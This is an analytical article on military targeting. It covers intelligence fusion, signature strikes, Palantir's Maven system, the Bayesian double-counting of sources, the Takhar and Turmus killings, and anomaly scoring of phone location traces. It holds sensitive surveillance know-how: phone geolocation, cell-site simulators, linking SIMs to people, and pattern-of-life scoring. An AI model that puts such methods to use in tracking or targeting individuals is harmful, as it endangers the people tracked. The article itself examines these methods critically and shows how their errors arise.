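# Choosing Targets from Movement Patterns: Intelligence Fusion, Algorithmic Ranking and Human Approval

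## From intelligence report to target

Targeting is the military process of choosing whom or what to attack, ranking the choices, and matching a weapon or other means to each. Staffs work from intercepted phone signals, drone video, satellite pictures and informers' reports, and they now receive more than they can review. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites this figure and adds that American military drones and satellites collect far more. Armed forces therefore use software for much of the first review, to look for patterns and present possible targets to a human. Police forces and immigration agencies use related methods.

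An invented case shows the steps. A drone films a pickup truck leaving a walled compound, and an aircraft overhead logs a phone moving along the same road (collection). The phone's SIM number is already on file as a selector, an identifier that an intelligence service uses to track a device. An analyst combines the video and the phone record with an informer's report that a militant commander sleeps at the compound. Combining reports from different sources into one record about a person or place is called fusion. The analyst concludes that the commander is in the truck (identification) and proposes the truck as a target (nomination). Staff officers place it above or below other candidates (ranking). A lawyer and an operations officer check it against the law, the standing orders and the likely harm to bystanders (review). A senior officer says yes (approval), the drone fires (strike), and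 analysts study the video to see what the missile hit (assessment).

Nobody in this chain has to see the passenger's face. The lawyer and the senior officer work from a record that other people built, so if the phone now belongs to the commander's cousin, the mistake will carry through to the strike unless someone rechecks whose phone it is.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a public document, describes the American version of the sequence. Staff open an electronic folder for each proposed target and add intelligence until it meets a set standard. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. Air, land and sea components nominate the validated targets they want attacked in a given period. Staff merge these nominations into one ranked list and draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and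 munitions to run out. The joint commander then approves, changes or rejects the list. Legal review begins before ranking and continues after it, because staff must also estimate the civilian harm from each weapon they consider.

Vetting is a further, optional check in which intelligence agencies from outside the command review whether the target is what the nominating staff think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. Staff are least likely to send a target for vetting when they are confident about it, so vetting can miss confident errors. Assessment after the strike covers damage to the target, how the munition performed, harm to bystanders and whether to attack again. It may well expose a wrong identification,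 but that is not its main purpose.

### Names, signatures and fixed sites

The truck in the invented case carried a named man. In a signature strike, attackers do not know the names of the people they target, and choose them because their behaviour matches a pattern thought to be hostile. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the patterns that American officials, mostly anonymous, had described to reporters. They included training camps, convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, and armed men getting into trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, defined a target much more loosely, as a male between 20 and 40. The list is fragmentary, and the Obama administration never publicly confirmed any of it.

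A strike on a named person fails when somebody else is carrying the phone or sitting in the car. If the behaviour that prompted a signature strike has an innocent explanation, that strike fails too, and there is no name to check beforehand. Signature strikes therefore depend heavily on the pattern of life, a description of a person's or place's routine that analysts build from observations over time.

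In practice, the line between a strike on a named person and a signature strike can blur. Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, dates the first American drone strike to October 2001, in Afghanistan, and describes one in Yemen in November 2002. Informers and phone intercepts had led the CIA to Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner. A US analyst who had listened to recordings of al-Harithi for years recognised his voice on a satellite phone, giving directions to a driver, and a CIA drone destroyed the vehicle. Five other men died, including an American citizen the CIA did not know was there. Zenko counts this as a signature strike, but it seems more accurate to call it a strike on a named man and five unidentified passengers.

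In 2008 President Bush loosened the rules, letting operators in Pakistan attack convoys based on their appearance alone if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. President Obama kept the practice there and extended it to Yemen. By about 2012 the US National Security Agency was also experimenting with machine scoring of phone records in a programme called SKYNET.

Time matters as much as identity. Staff can study a barracks or a bridge for months because it stays put, and add it to a target bank, a stock of targets prepared for later attack. The entry can become outdated, however, if the building's use changes. A person in a car may be within reach for only minutes. For such cases American forces use a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), normally within the current day's operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of evidence to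 prepared and short-notice targets, but accept that staff may know less about the latter. They also note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly the whole sequence, with much less coordination and a shorter approval process.

### Software that recommends and weapons that choose

A decision support system is software that gathers information and makes recommendations while a human takes the formal decision. Militaries have used simple ones for decades, for example to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish these rule-based tools from newer ones that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data and often make it hard to trace how an input led to an output. They also distrust the word "support", since it assumes the software helps.

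*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives a more generous account of the software, listing six functions: it takes in data of all kinds, generates insights suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many people, and connects directly to existing systems. The automation is easy to overlook, but a system that drafts and sends the strike order once an officer clicks does more than advise.

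It is still not an autonomous weapon under American policy. The Pentagon's directive reserves that term for a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That article gives the example of the V2U, a Russian flying munition that reportedly can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition.

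That definition depends on whether a human intervenes, but does not specify how much the human must do. In journalist Katrina Manson's book on the US military's AI programme, reviewed by Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, an American officer described agreeing with the software's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, an early and enthusiastic user, told Manson that the system was a weapons system and that all of this would eventually be automated. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that decision support and autonomous weapons both affect the human role in targeting. That is a good reason to study them together. But *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) insists that objections to one do not automatically apply to the other. It also separates software that processes intelligence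 from software that nominates targets, because each raises problems of its own.

### The Maven Smart System

Palantir, an American data company, builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir became the main contractor.

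A user sees a map that combines many feeds. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS the number has since grown a good deal. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes. In the same program, the user can pick one, compare nearby aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, see how an algorithm ranks them, order the attack and watch the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer typed questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was used for this at the start of 2026, but the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove it after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

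Maven's first large wartime test was in Ukraine. From the spring of 2022, the American 18th Airborne Corps headquarters used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, which could then decide whether to strike them. Kraus reports that the corps sent 267 on its busiest day. Israel used its own systems, including Gospel and Lavender, in the war in Gaza from October 2023. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, American forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before the platform existed. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A strike during the same war hit a school in the city of Minab.

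The system has spread quickly, from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command was using it by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and that month the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme with stable funding. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). NATO bought its own version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s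 Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

### How such systems err

Suppose software scores every phone in a province by how closely its movements resemble those of known couriers. Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system treats a phone's owner as a suspect. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent people scored who land above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of real couriers who land below it. Lowering the threshold catches more couriers but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both error rates requires better data or a better model.

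An officer looking at the resulting list also needs to know its precision, the share of people on it who are really couriers. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of couriers in the whole population searched. Where couriers are very rare, a system can clear almost every innocent person and still produce a list of mostly innocent people, because the population contains so many of them. A developer can therefore truthfully quote a low false alarm rate for a system whose list is mostly wrong.

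Maven had low precision in its first deployment, in Somalia in 2017. Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were incorrect, and that the first special operations troops to receive it disconnected it. But during one raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom everyone watching the video had missed. Maven was detecting people and vehicles, which is much easier than telling a militant from a neighbour. The models have improved greatly since then.

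### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters first argue that the older methods worked badly. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, says that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software does the gathering, people have more time to think. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which both happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. One member of the Maven team has argued that AI on drone video would have saved the ten civilians whom an American strike killed in Kabul in 2021. Nobody can test that claim, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also holds that well-designed and properly used decision support may reduce civilian harm, provided that humans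 still judge whether each attack is lawful.

Supporters' best-known figure is that 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that needed about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from exercises and concerns staffing and speed. Like the totals from Iran, it does not include the share of targets that staff identified correctly.

Critics expect militaries to use the time saved to carry out more strikes, with no more thought given to each. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and of opaque models whose errors are hard to detect. Its deeper objection is that the law of war requires qualitative judgments about particular people and places, which statistical inference cannot provide. If commanders rely on inference in place of judgment,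 protection for civilians weakens without anyone having decided to weaken it. This argument depends on how people are likely to behave, and Nadibaidze and colleagues make it more cautiously. They say that in certain situations humans may not think critically enough about the output, and that much depends on the setting in which they use it.

Supporters mostly have in mind the chance that a given strike is a mistake, while critics also worry about the number of strikes. Software could lower the chance of a mistake and still leave more people wrongly killed if it lets a commander attack hundreds of targets a day, when staff could previously prepare only a few dozen.

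## Joining reports and devices to a person

A strike on a named person can hit the wrong person if staff have attached the name to the wrong phone, car or face. Most of the raw data comes without a name. A phone network logs a phone, a camera films a number plate, and a register lists whoever filled in a form some years ago. Analysts or their software have to decide whether these records concern the same man, and then whether he is the man now sitting in a particular truck.

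### What each source records

Phone metadata records which phones were in contact, when, and through which towers, but not the content of the calls. A mobile network has to track the rough location of every phone to route calls. Schneier explains in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* that phone companies can locate a phone more precisely by comparing data from several towers, which they often do to send help to emergency callers. This method doesn't work in much of Yemen because there is no coverage.

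A cell-site simulator locates a phone much more precisely. It imitates a phone tower, so phones within range connect to it. American forces mount one on a drone, which circles while the device measures the phone's signal strength from many points. Software then uses these measurements to infer the distance. The Intercept (2014) put the accuracy at 30 feet, or about nine metres, based on classified documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a former drone operator for the military's Joint Special Operations Command. That is accurate enough to identify a car, but not which passenger is carrying the phone.

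Neither method can locate a phone that is off. Analysts can then use internet data, since many apps transmit GPS positions and every login goes through some network. In 2012 a joint CIA and NSA mission flew 43 flights over six months and mapped the Wi-Fi networks of nearly every major town in Yemen. Anyone who logged into a known account on one of those networks revealed his location, even without a phone.

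Drone video locates a vehicle precisely and can follow it for hours, but it usually shows only a roof or a small figure. Street cameras capture faces and number plates, but only at fixed points. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* reports that Israeli intelligence broke into Iranian street cameras, payment platforms and security databases, uses AI to search the data, and also works with recruited insiders. Even this combination has limits. In early March 2026, Israel bombed a building in Qom when it expected dozens of members of Iran's Assembly of Experts to be meeting there, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official later said the aim had been to prevent the meeting.

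Official registers link phones and vehicles to names. Mounir Shehadeh, a retired Lebanese general, told Bulos that Israel has had access to Lebanon's databases of phone subscribers and vehicle registrations for two decades (*Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, 2026). A subscriber register identifies the person who signed for a SIM card, who may not be the person using it today.

Informers are often vague about location, but they may know who a man is and what he is planning, which cell towers and cameras don't record. They also guess, lie and pass on gossip. In The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, a former commander of a CIA-backed force in Kandahar said his men might have killed civilians because of faulty tips, and blamed the source of the tips.

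### Linking records to one person

The simplest way to link a SIM to a person is to look up its number in the register. Analysts may also recognise a voice, or notice that a new number calls the same relatives and the same commander as one that stopped being used last week, and conclude that the same man has replaced his SIM. The link is easier to make if he keeps his old handset, because the handset has its own serial number.

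Analysts can also look for a person through the phones of relatives and staff. SIDtoday's *Follow the 'Honey'* (2008), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes an Iraqi who took his phone apart whenever he went home. Analysts found him by tracking his wife's phone. Israeli officials described similar tracking of Iranian leaders through their bodyguards. Iran restricted the guards' phone use in 2025, but one official said this was only a temporary setback for the tracking, because a guard checks his phone the minute his shift ends. In each case the phone locates the wife or the guard, and analysts have to assume that the man they want is nearby.

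Bulos writes that platforms such as Maven standardize incoming data, tag and score it, and link it to identities across devices and accounts. One wrong link adds everything from a stranger's phone to the suspect's file. Files with more devices are more likely to contain such an error. The Intercept's drone operator said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards attached to their identity. If each link has a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 16 are right is 0.95^16, or about 44 percent.

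### Weighing several reports together

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For a claim H and a report E, the rule is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

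The left side is the odds after the report, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A report that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

In the invented case, suppose that before staff hear from anyone, they give a 10 percent chance that the militant commander sleeps at the walled compound. An informer reports the commander's presence 80 percent of the time when he is there and 20 percent when he is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If the informer reports that the commander is there, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31 percent.

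If three such informers report separately, staff can multiply the odds by 4 three times, which brings them to 64 to 9, or a probability of 88 percent. But this is valid only if the reports are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the commander is there, one informer's report does not change the probability of another's. In symbols, P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H), and the same must hold for "not H". This condition can hold when informers agree because they have all seen the commander, but it fails when they agree because they have talked to each other.

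Now suppose there is only one informer. He tells an American officer that the commander sleeps at the compound. He also tells a local policeman, who writes a report that an allied intelligence service copies into its own summary. The file holds three documents from three organisations, and an analyst who takes them for three sources arrives at 88 percent. But once the informer has spoken, the other two documents would appear whether he was right or wrong, so each has a ratio of 1 and the correct figure is still 31 percent. The analyst puts the chance of attacking the wrong place at 12 percent, when it is 69 percent.

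| Evidence in the file | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One informer, one report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One informer, three reports, counted correctly | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One informer, three reports, counted as three informers | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Dependence can also be partial. Suppose two informers are brothers. If the first wrongly reports that the commander is present, the second confirms it half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for a stranger. When the commander is there, the second brother still reports it 80 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of his report therefore drops from 4 to 1.6, and the two reports together give a 42 percent probability that the commander is present. Treating the brothers as strangers would give 64 percent.

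Few staff officers write these sums out, but anyone who grows more confident as agreeing reports pile up is doing a rough version of them. Doing this properly requires knowing where each report came from. *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) describes a headquarters where staff often did not know this. Lindsay served with an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008, and observed the staff work behind more than 200 raids. People freely copied and altered digital files to suit their own tasks, and discarded or lost track of where the data had come from. An analyst who finds the same claim in three such files cannot tell whether three people made it. This was a single unit, nearly two decades ago. Newer platforms could log the origin of every entry, but they can also spread copies much faster.

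A rule requiring two sources does not by itself establish who is carrying a phone. The operator quoted by The Intercept said that American strikes needed at least two sources of intelligence, but that both often involved data from the NSA. In Yemen, where his command had almost no informers, the phone signal was the first source and drone video the second. But a camera pointed at the phone's position will show a man or a car there whoever has the phone. The video therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps identify the person, unless it shows something that fits the suspect and few other people, such as a limp.

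White House spokesperson Caitlin Hayden told The Intercept that assessments never rested on a single piece of information and drew on a variety of sources and methods. She would not say whether strikes ever went ahead without human sources. The operator is one anonymous witness, but her reply does not contradict him, because it concerns the number of sources, not their independence.

### Lent phones, similar names and old records

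The operator described the work as "going after their phones" and hoping that the right person was holding them. Some targets didn't know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends, wives or children. Some Taliban leaders did know, so at meetings they mixed all their SIM cards in a bag and each drew one at random. If eight men did this, each card had a one in eight chance of going back to its previous user. A strike on a lent phone may kill a child, while a strike on a shuffled card would probably still hit some member of the Taliban.

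Locating a phone more precisely does not resolve doubt about who is carrying it. Suppose staff are 99 percent sure that the phone is in the truck and 70 percent sure that the commander still carries it. The chance that he is in the truck with it is 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69 percent. Perfect knowledge of the phone's position would raise that only to 70 percent.

Names are also hard to match, particularly when clerks and programs convert them from Arabic or Persian script. English-language reporting names the Lebanese man whose death closes this section as both Ahmad Turmus and Ahmad Tarmous, and his village as Talloosah, Tallousa and Talouseh. A program that requires identical spelling would record him as two people. Allowing looser matches may cause it to merge relatives and neighbours, and he shared his surname with the village's mukhtar, or headman.

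Machine translation can make a harmless message look like a threat. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an invented story that uses real technology, the words "launching soon" in an automatically translated text trigger an emergency procedure. The phrase could also refer to a shop or an election campaign, but the analyst cannot read the dialect of the original, and the duty translator is away. If one program translates all of a man's messages and always gets the same word wrong, that one mistake may explain ten alarming messages. An analyst who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence would then overestimate the threat.

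Records that were once correct can become dangerous when they go out of date. People sell cars, pass on phone numbers and leave armed groups, and nobody has a strong reason to update the file. An outdated record appears to have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

### The Takhar strike, 2 September 2010

On the morning of 2 September 2010, six vehicles carrying campaigners for Abdul Wahid Khorasani, a parliamentary candidate, were driving through Rustaq district in the northern Afghan province of Takhar. Zabet Amanullah, Khorasani's uncle and election agent, was with them. Ihsanullah, a schoolteacher in the last vehicle, said in *Kill/Capture*, a documentary for the American series Frontline (Grey and Edge, 2011), that two explosions destroyed one of the cars and that helicopters then fired on the survivors. Ten people died, including Amanullah, and seven were injured.

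ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced the same day that it had killed the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of Takhar, whom it also described as a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, a militant group. His name was Muhammad Amin. In its statement, reproduced in the Dutch blog post *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), ISAF also said that several passengers were carrying weapons. Afghan officials, including the provincial governor, immediately protested that the dead were civilians on an election campaign.

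Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, investigated the strike for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation. Clark interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the Special Forces unit responsible. Extracts in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) describe how the unit arrived at its target. A detainee in American custody gave information that led the unit to one of his relatives, Muhammad Amin, who really was the shadow deputy governor. Analysts monitored mobile phones and mapped the network around him. One of the numbers Amin called was in Kabul. For reasons never made public, the analysts came to believe that this SIM card had passed to Amin, who now used it under the alias "Zabet Amanullah".

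Amanullah was a real person, not an alias. He was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and later documented war crimes for a human rights project. He lived openly in Kabul, where he studied English and computing and had a share in a pharmacy. His past and his phone contact with Amin gave the analysts reason to look at him, but they wrongly treated a link between the two men as proof that they were the same person.

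The phone's user introduced himself as Zabet Amanullah, which should have counted heavily against the unit's theory that he was Muhammad Amin. The likelihood ratio compares how probable that introduction was under each theory. Amanullah would be expected to give his own name, while Amin would have had to choose that alias out of thousands, and it happened to be the name of a man he knew. Days of drone surveillance could confirm where the phone's user went, but could help identify him only if the analysts compared his movements with what they knew of each man.

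Other checks could have separated the two men, but the unit never looked into Amanullah's biography. According to The Independent's account of Clark's findings, passport stamps showed that Amanullah was in India for medical treatment when the analysts believed their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan. Watching election coverage on Afghan television might have been enough to tell the men apart. Amin later told an interviewer that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike. If the analysts intercepted that call, they had both men on it at the same time.

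The American military has defended the identification at every level. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, said in Kabul that the dead man had organised attacks there and in the north. About ten days later, an official review called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate", but accepted that civilians might have died. When Grey asked General David Petraeus, the commander in Afghanistan, why the military thought it had the right man, Petraeus replied, "we didn't think in this case, with respect, we knew." He cited days of continuous surveillance, "confirmed by other forms of intelligence". American officials told Frontline that Amanullah led a double life and that his real name was Mohammad Amin. One official with direct knowledge of the operation said that several sources showed him ordering attacks, and that insurgents had said after the strike that the Americans had killed their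 target. Officers from the unit told Clark that the technical evidence was irrefutable. *Killing the SIMs* (Gregory, 2014) quotes their reply to the objection that Amanullah was a real person, "We were not tracking the names, we were targeting the telephones."

Nobody outside the military can examine the intercepts, so part of this defence cannot be tested. The insurgents' remarks are weak support. ISAF had announced the death publicly, and Amin himself said he learned from the media that the attack was meant for him. Insurgents who talked about it may only have been repeating ISAF's announcement. The convoy had a police escort for part of its journey because its members feared a Taliban attack, so guns in the cars would not have been surprising.

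The strongest evidence against the military's account is that Muhammad Amin was alive. Michael Semple, a former UN official and specialist on the Taliban, met him in March 2011. Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* quotes Semple's reasons for believing he was the right Amin: he had been deputy governor for Takhar, carried an identity card, and described family relationships that matched the Special Forces' own notes. Semple had worked with Amanullah, the man who was killed, and Clark had met him, which could have influenced their opinion of him. But the evidence that Amin was alive does not depend on that opinion, and it is very hard to reconcile with the American account.

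The attack killed five close relatives of Habib Rahman, including two of his brothers. He later asked a British court to review the role of a UK police agency, the Serious Organised Crime Agency, in compiling the target list. The agency replied that it attached conditions to the intelligence it shared and would not normally allow its use where killing was the primary option. The judge dismissed the claim. Gregory doubts that such conditions can work, because staff can hardly withdraw a piece of intelligence once they have combined it with everything else.

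### The killing of Ahmad Turmus, 16 February 2026

Ahmad Turmus, 62, lived in Talloosah, a Lebanese village less than three miles from the Israeli border. On a Monday afternoon in February 2026, during a ceasefire that had begun in November 2024, an Israeli officer telephoned him and asked in Arabic whether he wanted to die alone or with those around him. Relatives told Bulos that he answered "Alone" and hung up. He walked to his car and drove off. Two missiles hit the car less than 30 seconds later.

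The relatives differ on some details. Those who spoke to Bulos said that the family begged the man to escape, perhaps in disguise, and that his wife was coming in as he left. In L'Orient-Le Jour's *The Israeli army called a man in Tallousa on Monday*, one of the man's sons and a cousin said he was at his uncle's house, and the son denied that the man's wife and children tried to dissuade him. The cousin added that the man, on his way out, ordered a 13-year-old boy away from the car because a drone was following him. Both versions include the call, the question and the two missiles.

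Shafaq News' *Israeli strike kills one person in southern Lebanon* (2026) reported that the Israeli army confirmed the strike and said it had hit a Hezbollah operative. The army later called Turmus a liaison officer who was trying to rebuild Hezbollah's military infrastructure and coordinated military and economic matters with the villagers. His family said he was a former fighter who had moved to administrative work later in life and, during the ceasefire, had been arranging repair teams and civil defence crews to get the village running again. Hezbollah claimed him as a member in a death notice but did not respond to L'Orient-Le Jour's request for comment.

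In Takhar, the military and its critics disagreed about who the dead man was. The dispute over Ahmad Turmus is about what he did, since nobody disputes that Israel killed the man it meant to kill. Membership in Hezbollah does not establish his role, because Hezbollah is a political party and provides local services as well as being an armed force. Israel published aerial footage of the strike and an accusation, but no evidence that would let an outsider judge his role.

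No one outside the Israeli military has established why it chose him, or why it chose that day. Bulos lists things that could have drawn attention to him. He lived in a village that supported Hezbollah and that drones watched constantly. An Israeli strike killed one of his sons, who had been a Hezbollah fighter, in February 2024, and another son was injured when Israel detonated Hezbollah's pagers that September. His work brought him into regular contact with the organisation. Like the three documents in the invented file, these facts are not independent, although nobody copied them from one another. A father of Hezbollah members in a Hezbollah village will have Hezbollah contacts whether or not he does anything military, so a system that scored each fact separately would count his family and his address several times.

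It is also uncertain how much software contributed to the choice of Turmus as a target. Bulos writes that an algorithm picked him, but the supporting testimony concerns Israeli methods in general. It comes mainly from an anonymous AI specialist who used to work with defence firms, and from an Israeli colonel who said in 2023 that a system could do in seconds what had taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. Neither described Turmus's file. An intelligence officer could have chosen him without any algorithm, since his position in the village was no secret. He had not changed phones, telling his family that the Israelis already knew him.

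He switched off his smartphone the day before his death, and on the Monday he attended a council meeting in another village without it. The call came soon after he returned and switched the phone on. The phone may have given away his position, but the officer could not have reached him while it was off, and his family said the drone had been overhead all day.

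## Reading a routine from location traces

Once analysts have linked a phone to a person, its past locations can show where that person sleeps, works and spends the evening. The same method works when they cannot identify the phone's owner, as in a signature strike. Software can carry out every step, from processing the raw location points to listing unusual days.

### From points to stays

A location trace is a list of points, each with a latitude, a longitude and a time. Some of the points are wrong. A phone that briefly connects to a distant tower can appear to jump 20 kilometres and back within a minute, so analysts first delete points that imply impossible speeds. They also have to decide whether to drop people with very few points. An intelligence service that keeps them has to judge them on very little history. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) used Geolife, a set of real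 GPS traces that Microsoft collected mainly in Beijing between 2007 and 2012, and dropped anyone with fewer than 100 points in the city or fewer than 50 stays, which left 70 people.

The next step is to group points into stays. Azarijoo and colleagues count a stay when a device remains within 200 metres for at least 30 minutes. If the points are numbered in order of time, points i to j form a stay when:

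distance(point i, point k) ≤ 200 m for every k from i to j, and time j − time i ≥ 30 minutes

A stay is a period when a location trace remains within a set radius for at least a set time, and movement between two stays is a trip. Both limits affect what an analyst sees later. In a dense town, a circle of that radius can contain both a clinic and a militant's safe house. A ten-minute roadside handover is too short to count as a stay, so it disappears, while a 40-minute queue at a checkpoint is recorded as one.

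Missing data can hide a person's movements. Azarijoo and colleagues let a stay continue through gaps of up to 12 hours, so that a phone that is off overnight does not split one night at home into two visits. This is sensible for volunteers in Beijing, but if a man switched his phone off at home at eight in the evening and on again at home at six, the method would record a night at home even if he had spent it elsewhere.

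Home is usually where a person stays overnight, and work is where they regularly spend long periods during the day. Both rules fail for a night watchman. Azarijoo and colleagues gave a language model these rules, a map of nearby businesses and each person's visiting habits, and had it assign one of 18 activities to every stay. It labelled 19 percent of stays as work and only 12 percent as home, which suggests that many overnight stays were missing from the data or mislabelled.

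With labelled stays, software can estimate how often a person is at each place at a given hour, how long they remain and where they go next. Azarijoo and colleagues found six typical kinds of day in an American travel survey, such as an office day and a school day, and described each person by their usual mix of these. In *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction*, Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues (2024) learned rules about sequences of visits from the histories of simulated people. One rule treats going to a barn or shed after a school as highly abnormal, so it would flag a teacher who had just bought livestock.

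### Scoring an invented week

An anomaly score measures how improbable a visit is, given the person's history. A simple version is the negative logarithm of the probability:

score(visit) = −log2 P(visit | history)

A visit can be scored by the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a visit with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 and one with a probability of 1/64 scores 6. In *Back to Bayesics*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) calculate a visit's probability by multiplying three others: the probability that the person arrives somewhere at that hour, the probability of that type of place given the hour, and the probability of staying that long given the hour and type of place. They score the visit as one minus the result, which ranks visits in the same order as the logarithmic score. Logarithmic scores can also be added across visits if the visits are independent.

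Take a mechanic who lives near the walled compound in the invented case. Staff have nine weeks of his phone's locations, or 63 days. In the daytime he was at his garage on 48 days, at home on 8 and at the market on 7. In the evening he was at home on 55 days and at his brother's house on 8. A place he had never visited would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, so staff add one imaginary visit to "somewhere new" to each set of counts, which brings the totals to 64. The garage then has a daytime probability of 48/64 and a score of 0.4. His next week looks like this:

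| Day | Daytime (score) | Evening (score) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Garage (0.4) | Home (0.2) | 0.6 |
| Tuesday | Garage (0.4) | Home (0.2) | 0.6 |
| Wednesday | Market (3.2) | Home (0.2) | 3.4 |
| Thursday | Garage (0.4) | Brother's house (3.0) | 3.4 |
| Friday | Home (3.0) | Home (0.2) | 3.2 |
| Saturday | Garage (0.4) | Walled compound (6.0) | 6.4 |
| Sunday | Garage (0.4) | Home (0.2) | 0.6 |

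Saturday stands out because the phone was at the compound where the militant commander may sleep that evening. The mechanic may have gone there to repair the pickup truck. An evening at a wedding in an unfamiliar village would have scored the same, because the model records only that the place is new. The score also depends on how long staff have watched him. With one week of records instead of nine, a new place would score 3.0.

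Friday's score comes from a flaw in the model, which ignores the day of the week. He spent the daytime at home on eight of the nine earlier Fridays. Counting Fridays separately, again with one imaginary visit, gives a probability of 8/10 and a score of 0.3. But it also leaves only nine days of data, and splitting the data further, for example by season, leaves even fewer.

If 100,000 people in the province each spend one evening in 64 somewhere new, about 1,560 of them will do so tonight.

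### Unusual compared with what

The mechanic's score shows whether a visit is unusual for him. Analysts may also want to know whether the visit is unusual for the population, or whether his movements resemble those of a known suspect, and the answers to these questions can differ.

*BeSTAD* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare worker who commutes to a night shift at midnight every week. Software that compares her with the whole population may flag her. Duan and colleagues make the same point about a late-night drive through a city centre, which is odd for a commuter but normal for a taxi driver. Comparing people with their own past avoids these false alarms, but it misses anyone whose routine has been hostile from the start, such as a courier who has carried messages every Tuesday for a year.

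A system that measures how closely people resemble suspects needs examples of known suspects, such as the couriers whose travel SKYNET used as a model. It can flag a taxi driver who has never done anything unusual if he works on the roads that couriers use.

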